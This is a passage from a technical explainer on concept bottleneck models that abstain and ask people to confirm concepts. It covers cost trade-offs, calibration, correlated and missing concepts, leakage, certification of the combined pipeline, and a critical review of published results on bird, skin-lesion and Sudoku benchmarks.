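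Asking about concepts saves effort only if it resolves enough cases. A person still has to decide the whole case if the model abstains after confirmation, and the confirmations then come on top of the full review. Let R be the cost of a full review, n the number of confirmations per case, c the cost of each and r the share of cases they resolve. Confirmation reduces the total cost if

n × c < r × R.

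For cases like the two-concept example, n is 2 and r is 0.54, so each confirmation must cost less than 27% of a full review. At the clinic's price of $30 per review, the limit is $8.10. If two confirmations resolved only 20% of cases, the limit would be $3.

Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit as *work saved*, which is coverage minus the average share of concepts that people confirm per case. Suppose the clinic's dermatologists confirm two of 17 concepts on each of the 450 images where the model abstains, and this resolves 90 of them. Coverage rises from 55% to 64%. Subtracting 5.3 percentage points for the confirmations gives a work saved of 58.7%. This assumes each confirmation costs 1/17 as much as a full review, or $1.76. That is probably too low for a dermatologist, who must open and examine the image before answering any question, but the measure also accepts other costs.

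Reviewers can only confirm features they can see. Joren and colleagues assume that reviewers can determine every concept correctly, but a detector is often uncertain because the feature is hidden. On one bird photo, the method of Chauhan and colleagues selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Answers were still available in the test because the dataset labels every image with the typical features of its species, but a person looking at the photo might not be able to answer.

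Recording a hidden feature as absent can make classification much less accurate. Shin and colleagues tested this common practice on bird images where the detector had identified every feature correctly, so confirmation should have changed nothing, but the classification error rose to more than seven times its original level. Reviewers therefore need a "cannot tell" option that leaves the detector's probability unchanged.

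### Language models that answer fixed questions

Some recent software uses the same structure with a language model in place of the concept detector. In a *typed decision model*, a developer writes a fixed set of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. The language model assigns each answer a probability, and a rule maps the answers to an action, such as allowing or blocking an AI agent's next step. Skirzyński and colleagues classify these systems as concept bottleneck models, with the questions as the concepts.

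Suppose an agent may send an email only if the recipient is a customer and the message contains no confidential figures. The language model gives a probability of 0.98 that the recipient is a customer and 0.30 that the message contains confidential figures. If the two answers are independent, the probability that the rule permits sending is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686, so at τ = 0.1 the system abstains. Asking about confidential figures has a gain of 0.202, compared with 0.010 for asking about the recipient. If a person finds no confidential figures, the probability rises to 0.98 and the agent sends the email. If the person finds some, the probability falls to zero and the system blocks the email. In both cases, the person does not have to check the recipient.

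A written rule gives a definite result once every answer is known, so confirming all the answers always resolves the case. A front-end model learned from data may remain uncertain, as in the 46% of two-concept cases. Skirzyński and colleagues found the same problem with a standard concept bottleneck model trained to check Sudoku grids to 99% accuracy. On the sharper of two image sets, the model still abstained on 42% of the grids it had deferred, even with the true value of every concept.

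Writing the rule by hand also protects it from mistakes in the training labels. When Skirzyński and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels on the Sudoku grids, a learned front-end model lost about five percentage points of accuracy, while the written rule lost none. People can write the rule by hand only where it is known, such as a company's policy on when its agent may send an email. Nobody can write down an exact rule for diagnosing melanoma from dots, streaks and blood vessels.

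## When the accuracy guarantee survives confirmation

A model with calibrated probabilities has a selective accuracy of at least 1 − τ. This guarantee covers one label probability per case, which a confirmation replaces with a new one. The guarantee carries over only if the new probability is also calibrated, as it is when the model's probabilities are correct and people answer truthfully. Calibration can fail when concepts are related, when the list of concepts leaves something out, or when the detector's output carries information that a person's answer erases.

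### Why a true answer keeps the probabilities calibrated

The two-concept example had a label probability of 0.651. Suppose 1,000 such cases arrive and a person confirms concept 1 in each of them.

| Answer for concept 1 | Cases | New label probability | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 700 | 0.822 | 575 |
| Absent | 300 | 0.252 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.651 on average | 651 |

The answers sort the cases into a group with more positives and a group with fewer. They do not change how many positives there are, so the average stays at 0.651. The general argument has four steps:

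1. If the model's probabilities are correct, the label probability is the share of positives among all cases that look the same to the model.
2. A true answer splits these cases into those with the concept and those without it.
3. The recomputed label probability is the share of positives in the case's new, smaller group.
4. Every case with a final probability of t therefore belongs to a group in which a share t is positive. The final probabilities are calibrated, and the earlier proof applies to them with the same τ.

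The expected value of Pr(y = 1 | x, c_k) over the possible answers for concept k is Pr(y = 1 | x).

The accuracy guarantee still holds if the system stops asking questions as soon as the model becomes confident. Whenever the questions stop, the current probability is still the share of positives among cases with the same image and the same answers. The system may also choose the next concept in any way that uses only information the model already has. The argument would fail if a reviewer looked at the image and confirmed concepts only for lesions that look dangerous, because that choice depends on information the model does not have.

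The argument assumes correct probabilities, and calibration before confirmation does not ensure that they are correct afterward. Suppose a model gives a label a probability of 0.65, and its detector gives one concept a probability of 0.5. The label probability rises to 0.95 if a person confirms that the concept is present and falls to 0.35 if it is absent, but the true values are 0.80 and 0.50. Both pairs average 0.65, so the model is calibrated before confirmation and overconfident after it. An operator should therefore check the calibration of both the original and the recomputed probabilities.

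### When confirmation can lower coverage

Joren and colleagues write that confirmation will in principle always improve coverage. More precisely, it cannot lower coverage if τ stays fixed and people confirm concepts only on cases where the model abstains, but it may leave coverage unchanged.

Confirming concepts on cases the model has already accepted can lower coverage. Suppose a case has a label probability of 0.92, which rises to 0.98 if a certain concept is present and falls to 0.68 if it is absent. The detector gives the concept a probability of 0.8. At τ = 0.10, the model would answer all such cases and be right on 92% of them. If people confirm the concept every time, the model abstains on the fifth of cases where the concept is absent and is right on 98% of the rest. The gain in accuracy may be worthwhile, but confirmation is usually meant to raise coverage.

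Further questions have the same effect once a case is resolved. At τ = 0.20, the two-concept example gives these results:

| Procedure | Share of cases answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm concept 1, then concept 2 only if the model still abstains | 82% | 84.4% |
| Always confirm both | 54% | 97.0% |

When concept 1 is present, the label probability is 0.822 and the model can answer. If a person then confirms concept 2 and finds it absent, the probability drops to 0.60 and the model abstains again. Both procedures keep the promised 80% accuracy. A plan that fixes all confirmations in advance works like the second row, so a larger budget can produce fewer answers than a smaller one, though never fewer than with no confirmation.

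### Concepts that occur together

The averaging formula assumes that concepts are independent given the image. Suppose the detector correctly gives concept 1 a probability of 0.2 and concept 2 a probability of 0.1, but concept 2 never occurs without concept 1. The label probability is 0.6 when both are present, 1.0 when only concept 1 is present, and 0.3 when concept 1 is absent.

| | Model's label probability | True label probability |
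|---|---|---|
| Before confirmation | 0.432 | 0.400 |
| After "concept 1 present" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| After "concept 1 absent" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Once a person confirms concept 1, the model still gives concept 2 a probability of 0.1 and computes the probability of "yes" as 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.96. But concept 2 is present in half of the cases that have concept 1, so the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.80. At τ = 0.10 the model answers "yes", and a fifth of those answers are wrong, twice the guaranteed maximum of a tenth.

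Before confirmation the model was off by only 0.03, so a calibration test on unconfirmed cases could easily miss the problem. Asking about concept 2 as well would remove the error, because no detector probabilities would be left in the calculation. But the system stops asking as soon as the probability leaves the abstention band, so it doesn't reach concept 2. An overstated probability is more likely to leave the band, so the stopping rule tends to select cases where the model is overconfident.

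A model can also abstain more often than it needs to if it doesn't account for correlations between concepts. If streaks and irregular vessels tend to occur together and both point to melanoma, confirming streaks should raise the probability of irregular vessels. A model that treats the two as independent therefore understates the probability of melanoma.

Rules that require many conditions at once are especially sensitive to the assumption that the conditions are independent. Suppose a form is complete only if it has 27 entries, and the detector gives each entry a probability of 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.058, so at τ = 0.10 the model is confident enough to answer "incomplete" without human confirmation. But if all 27 entries are on one page that is either there or missing, the form is complete with a probability of 0.9, and nine in ten of these answers are wrong.

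### Models that update the other concepts

A *stochastic concept model* predicts how concepts vary together, so one confirmation can change the probabilities of the rest. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add this ability to a model that someone has already trained. They turn each concept's probability q into a score, ln(q / (1 − q)), and treat the scores as draws from a joint normal distribution. A small added network learns the covariances, which measure how strongly the scores move together. When a person confirms one concept, every other score shifts by

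(covariance with the confirmed score / variance of the confirmed score) × change in the confirmed score.

In the example above, the two scores start at −1.39 and −2.20. The method enters "present" as a probability just below 1, say 0.99, which raises the first score by 5.98. If the ratio in the formula is 0.37, the second score rises by 2.2, to about zero, and the probability of concept 2 becomes 0.5. The label probability is then 0.80, and the model rightly still abstains.

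The repair is approximate. If concept 1 is absent, the same ratio lowers concept 2's value only to about 0.03, when it should be zero. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the two updated values average about 0.13 instead of the original 0.10, so the update does not strictly preserve the average on which the calibration argument depends. These figures use the centre of each score's distribution.

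Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Without corrections, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 67.4% for the original model. A summary measure of accuracy over the course of corrections rose from 0.955 to 0.968. Training the added network took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model, and switching it off restores the original predictions exactly. The evidence comes from one dataset and mainly concerns accuracy, so an operator still has to test whether the probabilities are calibrated after a confirmation.

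Some links between concepts don't require a new model. If a category such as wing colour can have only one value, confirming that value should set all the others to "absent".

### Concepts missing from the list

The averaging formula also assumes that the image gives no further information about the diagnosis once the concepts are known. Suppose a lesion's size matters but is not one of the concepts. Of 1,000 lesions with a certain combination of concepts, 950 are melanomas, so the front-end model gives this combination a probability of 0.95. The detector recognises the concepts easily in the 800 large lesions, 98% of which are melanomas. It is unsure about the 200 small ones, 83% of which are melanomas.

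The model classifies the large lesions on its own and the small ones after a person has confirmed their concepts. Its stated accuracy is 95% for both groups, which is correct over all 1,000 lesions, but only 83% of the answers that depend on confirmation are right. The cases that reach a reviewer are not a random sample, and whatever made them difficult for the detector may also be related to the label.

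Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of a missing concept using images of fictional robots that belong to one of two types. The type depends on several body features, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images. Annotators who listed the features they saw might define six foot concepts, one for each shape. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes, so the correct label for all six foot concepts is "absent" for these robots.

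| Foot concepts | Accuracy on foot shapes seen in training | Accuracy on unseen foot shapes |
|---|---|---|
| One concept: pointy or flat | 93% | 91% |
| Six concepts, one per shape seen in training | 92% | 77% |

These figures are for models that answer every case, after every concept has been corrected. Further confirmation can't improve accuracy on the robots in the last cell, because no concept on the list describes their feet. Overall, the model with six foot concepts stayed about two percentage points below an ordinary network, which reached 88%. Elbows also affect a robot's type but were on neither list, which helps explain why even the better model fell short of the 99% that someone who knew every feature could reach.

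Unlike these models, a selective classifier can abstain whenever the confirmed concepts form a combination that never occurred in training, such as a robot with none of the six known foot shapes. In this test, it would then answer 60% of cases with 92% accuracy, instead of all cases with about 86% accuracy.

Some newer designs pass extra information from the image to the label along with the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them, and none did better than the ordinary network when the list had only the six foot shapes. One of the three stored whether an unseen foot was pointy, and a separate classifier trained on such feet could read this from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy. But the model stored it in a different form from the one it had learned for familiar feet, so its own label predictor made little use of it.

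A listed concept can also have no effect on the prediction. A designer may restrict the front-end model to agree with expert opinion, for example by requiring that knees never count against one of the two robot types. Knees are in fact evidence against that type, so the restriction sets their weight to zero. Before correction, the restricted model was more accurate because it ignored knees, which the detector identified no better than chance. Correcting every concept then added one or two percentage points to its accuracy, against about eight for the unrestricted model. Choosing the design by its accuracy before confirmation would have led to the wrong choice.

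Where missing concepts cost a lot of accuracy, Joren and colleagues suggest that an operator may do better with an ordinary selective classifier.

### Leakage

*Leakage* is information about the label that a detector's output contains beyond the concept's true value. For example, a detector might give streaks a higher probability on large lesions than on small ones, whether or not there are streaks. A front-end model trained on these outputs learns to infer lesion size from them, and it loses this information when a dermatologist's answer replaces the output. The calibration argument requires each answer to add to the information the model has, but with leakage, an answer also removes some.

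In the robot example, this lowered accuracy by as much as 18.3 percentage points. Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP, a program that matches images with text, to label the concepts in the training images. The resulting concept model classified 71.9% of robots correctly without help. Accuracy fell to 60.8% when the model was given the true value of one concept per robot, 57.3% with up to three concepts, and 53.6% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two types.

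Wrong machine labels could also have caused this fall, so the researchers ran a test to separate the two causes. They gave each model back its own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent", as if a person had supplied them. Rounding keeps every predicted label the same and removes only the extra detail in the detector's output. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they replaced.

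| Source of the concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that determines the robot's type | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Features visible in the training images | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same features, with labels from CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| A language model's list | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words that CLIP ranked | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With machine-made concepts, most or all of the loss occurred even though the answers added no new information. When the concept labels were accurate, the model's own answers had no effect, and true answers helped a great deal.

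An operator can run this test before any reviewer starts work because it needs only images and their final labels. The test needs some care with a conceptual safeguard, which averages over the detector's probabilities. Rounding 0.6 up to "present" discards genuine uncertainty as well as leaked information, so a small loss is normal. It is a warning sign if true answers do no better than the model's own.

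A model with a lower published leakage score can lose more accuracy when it receives its own answers. One such score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. With the concepts visible in training, Skirzyński and colleagues found a score of 0.052 for the standard concept model and 0.002 for an *energy-based* one, which predicts from the image until someone corrects a concept. The standard model lost no accuracy when it received its own answers, but the energy-based model lost 6.0 percentage points. Its score was low because it did not use its predicted concepts before the first correction. The scores come from a single training run.

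Results on real images were similar. On the skin-lesion collection that Joren and colleagues also used, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the concepts. When the labels came from CLIP, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%. On photographs of 25 bird species, a model with machine-labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after full correction, so its high initial accuracy did not indicate how it would respond to correction.

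### Ways to reduce leakage

A conceptual safeguard trains its front-end model on true concept labels, so the model cannot learn to use leaked information. Other methods try to remove this information from the detector's output.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training rewards each output for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. On Shapes3D, a set of images of simple objects, an ordinary concept model's outputs removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the task. Their *minimal* concept model penalises whatever part of an output the concept's true value cannot predict, which reduced the figure to zero.

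The penalty can lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. In these tests, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some relevant features from the list. With the strictest penalty, accuracy in naming shapes on Shapes3D fell from 100% to 30.1%, so the ordinary model had obtained most of its accuracy from leaked information. Accuracy in naming bird species fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. A selective classifier that is less accurate before confirmation can usually answer fewer cases unaided. But the penalty also made corrections more reliable. Fixing several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary models, while minimal models with a weak or moderate penalty improved the most.

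Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the concept outputs contain about the image, while rewarding them for predicting the concepts and the label. They report less leakage and more effective corrections, without the minimal models' loss of accuracy. On aPY, a collection of object photographs, the accuracy of one standard design rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, but several designs became slightly less accurate on a set of animal photographs. The contrast with the minimal models may come from the concept lists, since removing leaked information reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts already contain most of what the task requires.

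With less leakage, the probabilities are more likely to stay calibrated after confirmation, but none of these methods guarantees it. The operator therefore has to measure the accuracy of the system that people will use.

### Why certifying the unaided model is not enough

Even with perfect probabilities and truthful answers, confirmation preserves only the guarantee that each case is correct with probability at least 1 − τ. Average accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and doubtful cases, which confirmation changes, so a τ chosen to meet an average accuracy target may no longer meet it.

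Suppose τ is 0.10 and the accuracy target is 97%. Of every 1,000 cases, the model answers 600 unaided and gets 98% of them right, so these answers meet the target. People confirm concepts on the other 400, and the model can then answer 200 of these with 91% accuracy.

| Answers | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 600 | 588 | 98.0% |
| After confirmation | 200 | 182 | 91.0% |
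| All | 800 | 770 | 96.25% |

The unaided answers and the confirmed cases are both more than the guaranteed 90% accurate at threshold τ, but the system misses its 97% target. The unaided answers include many easy cases with probabilities near 0 or 1. The confirmed cases all started inside the abstention band, and many are now just outside it.

To reach 97% accuracy with all 800 answers, the 200 confirmed ones would have to be 94% accurate. The operator can instead set a stricter threshold for confirmed answers. Suppose the model gives 50 of them a probability of 0.94 and the other 150 just over 0.90. If it returns only those 50 along with the 600 that didn't need confirmation, it gets 635 of 650 answers right, or 97.7%. It could add about 60 of the other 150 before accuracy fell to 97%. Confirmation then raises coverage from 60% to about 71%, rather than the 80% that seemed possible with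 the original threshold.

Published tests do not always make this adjustment. In their Sudoku tests, Skirzyński and colleagues set the threshold once, using boards without confirmation, and kept it for every number of confirmations. They chose it to meet a 99% accuracy target for unaided answers, so the coverage figures after confirmation do not come with a 99% accuracy guarantee.

### Certifying the combined pipeline

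For models whose probabilities are not calibrated, Joren and colleagues suggest choosing τ on labelled data with the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv. They do not describe how to do this with confirmation in place. The earlier six-step procedure works if the operator treats the model, the questions and the reviewers as one system:

1. **Freeze the rules for confirmation along with the model.** These include how the system chooses concepts, how many it may ask about per case, when it stops, what happens after "cannot tell", and which reviewers answer.
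2. **Fix the candidate settings.** Each one can combine a threshold for unaided answers with a stricter threshold for confirmed ones.
3. **Have reviewers confirm concepts on the certification set.** They should work as they will in daily use and must not see the true label.
4. **Run every candidate on the recorded answers.** For each, count all the answers the system gives and all the errors among them, whether or not a person helped.
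5. **Bound the error rates and select a candidate as in the original procedure.**

Reviewers don't have to repeat their work for each candidate. If the system asks one question at a time, the order of the questions depends on the probabilities and the earlier answers, and the thresholds determine only when the questions stop. The operator can therefore record answers until every candidate would have stopped, then use only the first part of the record for candidates that stop sooner.

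Certification can require a large set of labelled cases. To certify 97% accuracy with 95% confidence at one setting fixed in advance, at most 15 of 800 answers may be wrong, and the example above had 30 wrong answers. The stricter setting, which answers 650 of every 1,000 cases, has an error rate of 2.3%. Certifying it would take roughly 1,900 answers, which means labelling about 2,900 cases, and reviewers would have to confirm concepts on nearly 1,200 of those cases.

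With confirmation, a stricter threshold sends some previously accepted cases to a reviewer, and the model may then answer them differently. The total number of errors may therefore not fall as the threshold becomes stricter. This makes a binary search that relies on errors falling unsafe, but a fixed list of candidate thresholds remains valid.

The binomial bound also requires the results for single cases to be independent. They are not independent when many cases share a confirmation budget, because whether a lesion gets a confirmation then depends on which other lesions arrive that day. The operator can avoid this by setting a limit per case, or by having people confirm every concept whose gain exceeds a fixed value, though the second option leaves the daily workload uncertain. If cases must share a budget, the operator can certify over whole batches, but this takes many days of data.

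Even when the combined system is certified, confirmed answers can be much less accurate than unaided ones. A clinic that wants a limit on each group's error rate can compute two bounds and divide the permitted 5% chance that either bound is wrong between them. Confirmed answers are usually the smaller group, so they determine how large the certification set has to be.

Some datasets already contain the true value of every concept, and an operator could use these values instead of asking reviewers. This is much cheaper and lets the operator test many confirmation rules. The resulting certificate holds only if reviewers' answers in daily use match the values in the dataset.

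## How much coverage confirmation has bought in tests

Joren and colleagues tested conceptual safeguards on birds, skin lesions and synthetic data. Skirzyński and colleagues later used images of completed Sudoku grids to test concept models that abstain. Both groups took each confirmed value from the dataset, so their results show what confirmation achieves when reviewers never make mistakes.

### Birds, skin lesions and synthetic data

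Joren and colleagues used six yes/no tasks:

- Two tasks ask whether a photograph shows a warbler or whether it shows a flycatcher. Both use 112 concepts, such as whether the wings are red.
- Two tasks use skin images with 17 concepts. One is to detect melanoma, the other to detect either melanoma or basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer.
- Two tasks use 100,000 computer-generated cases each, with three concepts. The researchers reversed some concept values at random, more often in one dataset than in the other. A detector cannot predict these reversals, so it is less accurate on the noisier data.

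Joren and colleagues trained on 80% of the cases, tested on the rest, and measured coverage with confirmation budgets of 0, 10, 20 and 50%. They compared the safeguard with a plain concept model that has the same detectors and front-end model but does not average over the possible combinations of concepts. People confirmed randomly chosen concepts with the plain model and the concepts with the highest gain with the safeguard (labeled "targeted confirmation" in the table). The researchers also tested an ordinary network that predicts the label directly from the image.

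These are some of the coverage figures for a 20% budget:

| Task | τ | Ordinary network | Plain model, unaided | Plain model, random confirmation | Safeguard, unaided | Safeguard, targeted confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 0.05 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatcher | 0.05 | 0.0% | 26.9% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 52.9% |
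| Melanoma | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| Skin cancer | 0.20 | 86.6% | 11.0% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 85.4% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 0.10 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 44.7% |
| Synthetic, more noise | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On flycatchers, coverage rose from 26.9% to 46.2% when people confirmed random concepts for the plain model, and reached 84.6% with the safeguard and targeted confirmation. The second gain arises because the safeguard averages over the concepts and because people confirm better-chosen ones. Joren and colleagues report 63.5% for a safeguard with random confirmation, so averaging accounts for about 17 percentage points of that gain and the choice of concepts for about 21.

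The paper's text also gives 63.5% as the safeguard's starting coverage, while its table lists 0.0%. The two figures are compatible if 63.5% already includes the random confirmations. But according to the text, averaging makes little difference on flycatchers without confirmation, while in the table it reduces coverage from 26.9% to zero.

Targeted confirmation helped most on melanoma and flycatchers. On the noisier synthetic data, it was the only method that raised coverage above zero. On skin cancer, it added only 2.4 percentage points of coverage at τ = 0.10, and at τ = 0.05 the safeguard had zero coverage at every budget. Joren and colleagues attribute such differences to how good the concept annotations are and how relevant the concepts are to the label.

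The ordinary network sometimes did about as well without human help. It answered 86.0% of warbler images at τ = 0.05, and on skin cancer at τ = 0.20 it answered slightly more images than the safeguard with confirmation. But on melanoma it answered none at any of the four thresholds in the tables. Because it sometimes does well, an operator should try an ordinary selective classifier before collecting concept labels and confirmations.

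### How far to trust these figures

The test sets appear to have been small. The paper does not state their sizes, but 84.62% is 44 of 52, and the other flycatcher figures also fit 52 images. The same method gives 70 images for melanoma, 82 for skin cancer and 150 for warblers. A single image changes a flycatcher percentage by almost two points, and the tables include no standard errors. Certifying 95% accuracy takes at least 59 answers without an error, so even a perfect score on the 52 flycatcher images would not be enough.

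The tables give coverage for each τ but not the measured accuracy of the answers. Two models with the same τ have the same minimum accuracy only if both are calibrated. The plain model ignores the detector's uncertainty, so it is likely to be overconfident. Where it answers more cases than the safeguard does, as on flycatchers before confirmation, it may also get more of them wrong.

Some entries in the table do not fit a fixed threshold. For the less noisy synthetic data, the published formula gives at most about 59% of cases a label probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, even when all the concepts are known. But the table lists 80.4% coverage at τ = 0.20 before any confirmation. On flycatchers at τ = 0.10, a 10% budget of random confirmations lowered the plain model's coverage from 44.2% to 38.5%. Coverage cannot fall at a fixed threshold if people confirm concepts only where the model abstains.

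The synthetic entries make more sense if each one is the highest coverage at which measured accuracy on the test set was at least 1 − τ. Operators could then compare the systems at equal accuracy, as they need to. But the researchers would have chosen each threshold on the same cases they used to measure accuracy, as in the naive rule, which often exceeded its error limit on new cases.

It is also unclear what the budget counts. Joren and colleagues write that it controls the number of examples to confirm. In an earlier draft, they allowed either an average number of concepts per case or a share of cases. A share of cases cannot explain the flycatcher results, where a 10% budget raised the safeguard's coverage at τ = 0.05 from 0% to 100%. At a fixed threshold, confirming concepts on a tenth of the birds could add at most ten percentage points to coverage. If the entries instead reflect measured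 accuracy, accuracy over all birds would have had to rise from below 80% to at least 95%, which is also too large a gain to come from a tenth of the birds.

If the budget is instead a share of all concept values, 20% means about 22 questions per bird and three or four per lesion. At τ = 0.05, confirmation would then reduce total human work for flycatchers only if each question took less than about 4% of the work of a full identification. For melanoma, each question would have to take less than about 14% of the work of a full diagnosis.

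The test data also differ from the data in everyday use. Joren and colleagues balanced the skin images to make the two labels equally common, but a clinic sees far fewer cancers than harmless lesions. For the bird images, they followed Koh and colleagues in giving every image of a species the same concept values, even for features hidden in the photograph.

### Larger budgets

With targeted confirmation, the safeguard's coverage changed with the budget as follows:

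| Task | τ | No confirmation | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 0.05 | 74.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Flycatcher | 0.05 | 0.0% | 100% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 4.3% | 38.6% | 52.9% | 70.0% |
| Skin cancer | 0.10 | 36.6% | 37.8% | 39.0% | 51.2% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 0.10 | 32.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% | 38.7% |
| Synthetic, more noise | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 29.6% |

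On the melanoma data, the first 10% of the budget added 34 percentage points of coverage, the next 10% added 14, and the last 30% added only 17. On the noisier synthetic data, the first 10% added nothing. When all of a case's concepts are uncertain, confirming one may not be enough to resolve the case, so coverage rises only after people have confirmed several.

In half of the rows, coverage fell at some point as the budget grew. For flycatchers, the drop from 100% to 84.6% amounts to eight birds. If the entries reflect measured accuracy, one bird could have caused the drop, because 95% accuracy allows two errors in 52 answers, and a third would rule out full coverage.

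On the synthetic data, the drop from 44.7% to 38.7% is about 1,200 of 20,000 test cases, so small samples are a less likely explanation there. One possible cause is that the safeguard plans its confirmations in advance, so a later answer can make the model uncertain again.

### Checking Sudoku grids

The Sudoku benchmark uses a known rule: a grid is valid if it meets 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block. Each condition is a concept that a person can check, so a full review takes 27 checks.

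Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 grids, half of them valid, and drew them with printed starting digits, handwritten entries and small pencil marks. They used 600 grids for training, 200 for choosing the threshold and 200 for testing, and repeated the experiment ten times. They tested two versions of the images, an easily read one with 50 pixels per cell and a blurred one with 10.

The accuracy target was 99% on the 200 grids used to choose the threshold. That was too few grids to certify 99% accuracy, which takes at least 299 answers without an error.

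When the model abstained, a person checked one concept at a time until the model could answer or the person reached a limit. The benchmark's main measure is work saved, which is coverage minus the average share of concepts checked over all grids.

The results for the standard concept bottleneck model, with standard errors over the ten runs, were:

| Checks allowed per deferred grid | Coverage, legible | Work saved, legible | Coverage, blurred | Work saved, blurred |
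|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% ± 5.9 | 79.8% ± 5.9 | 58.8% ± 3.8 | 58.8% ± 3.8 |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% ± 6.0 | 81.0% ± 6.2 | 64.7% ± 3.9 | 63.2% ± 4.0 |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% ± 6.0 | 81.9% ± 6.6 | 70.6% ± 3.4 | 66.6% ± 3.8 |
| Up to all 27 | 88.5% ± 6.0 | 74.5% ± 11.9 | 88.5% ± 1.0 | 66.6% ± 2.8 |

On legible images, up to three checks per deferred grid added 4.2 percentage points of coverage but required 2.1 points of human work. Removing the limit added another 4.5 points of coverage but required another 11.9 points of work, so people did more work than with no checks. The standard errors are large because results varied a lot between runs. Skirzyński and colleagues also compared results within each run, which removes much of this variation. Even so, the gain in work saved from up to three checks was not statistically significant for the standard model.

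Confirmation was more useful on blurred images. The detectors were right about 92.3% of concepts on these images and 97.5% on legible ones. Because each grid has 27 concepts, blurring raised the share of grids with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. It also lowered coverage without checks by 21 percentage points. Unlimited checks added 29.7 points of coverage on blurred images and 8.7 on legible ones, bringing both to 88.5%. This suggests that the remaining abstentions had little to do with the detectors' accuracy.

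### Why each further check resolves fewer cases

The system starts with the concept predicted to matter most, so later checks tend to be less informative. The easiest grids are also resolved early. On legible images, one check resolved an average of 19% of the standard model's deferred grids, three checks resolved 35%, and unlimited checks resolved 61%. The second and third checks thus added about 8 percentage points each, and the remaining 24 added about 1 point each.

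Most of the checking effort went to grids that the model never resolved. For every 100 legible grids, unlimited checking took as much work as 14 full reviews. About 11.5 reviews' worth of that work went to grids on which the model still abstained after all 27 checks, and only 2.5 went to the nine or so grids that the checks resolved.

These grids remain unresolved because of the front-end model. A single broken condition makes a grid invalid, and every invalid grid in the benchmark breaks at least two. Even when the standard front-end model receives the true value of every concept, it gives a grid with two broken conditions a 0.89 probability of being valid. The probability is 0.77 with three broken conditions and 0.54 with four. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from all 27 conditions, so 25 satisfied conditions outweigh two broken ones.

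Skirzyński and colleagues found the same weakness in two of three newer designs. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one probability, and the probabilistic model represents it by a distribution. The energy-based model also appeared in the robot tests. On legible images, the four designs compared as follows:

| Design | Work saved, no checks | Up to 3 checks | Up to all 27 | Deferred grids unresolved with all concepts known |
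|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 41.6% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 11.6% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 48.6% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 38.2% |

Only the concept embedding model saved significantly more work with unlimited checks, because its front-end model was more confident that grids with a few broken conditions were invalid. The energy-based model's averages include two runs with coverage counted as zero because no threshold met the 99% target.

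The work-saved measure understates the benefit of unlimited checking for Sudoku. If the model still abstains after 27 checks, the measure counts both the checks and a full review as work, but a person who has checked all 27 conditions already knows whether the grid is valid. Counting the checks on unresolved grids as part of the full review would raise the standard model's work saved to about 86% with unlimited checks and 84% with up to three, putting unlimited checking slightly ahead. The original measure is more reasonable for melanoma, because a dermatologist who has confirmed every concept may still have to examine the lesion again to make a diagnosis.

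### The black-box comparison and the accuracy target

An ordinary neural network trained on the same grids could answer only 2.6% of legible images and 4.3% of blurred ones at the 99% target, though on the warbler task it did almost as well as the safeguard. A likely reason, according to Skirzyński and colleagues, is that the ordinary network has to learn the whole validity rule at once, while a concept model learns separately to detect each condition and to combine them. The concept models were also trained on 27 concept labels per grid in addition to the final label, so the comparison shows the value of both the concept labels and the design.

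The benefit of confirmation also depends on how strict the target is. On legible images, the standard model could answer 99.4% of grids unaided at a 90% target, which left almost nothing for people to resolve. At a 95% target, it answered 94.8% unaided and 99.7% with unlimited checks. Those checks raised the work saved from 94.8% to 97.6%, whereas at a 99% target they reduced it.

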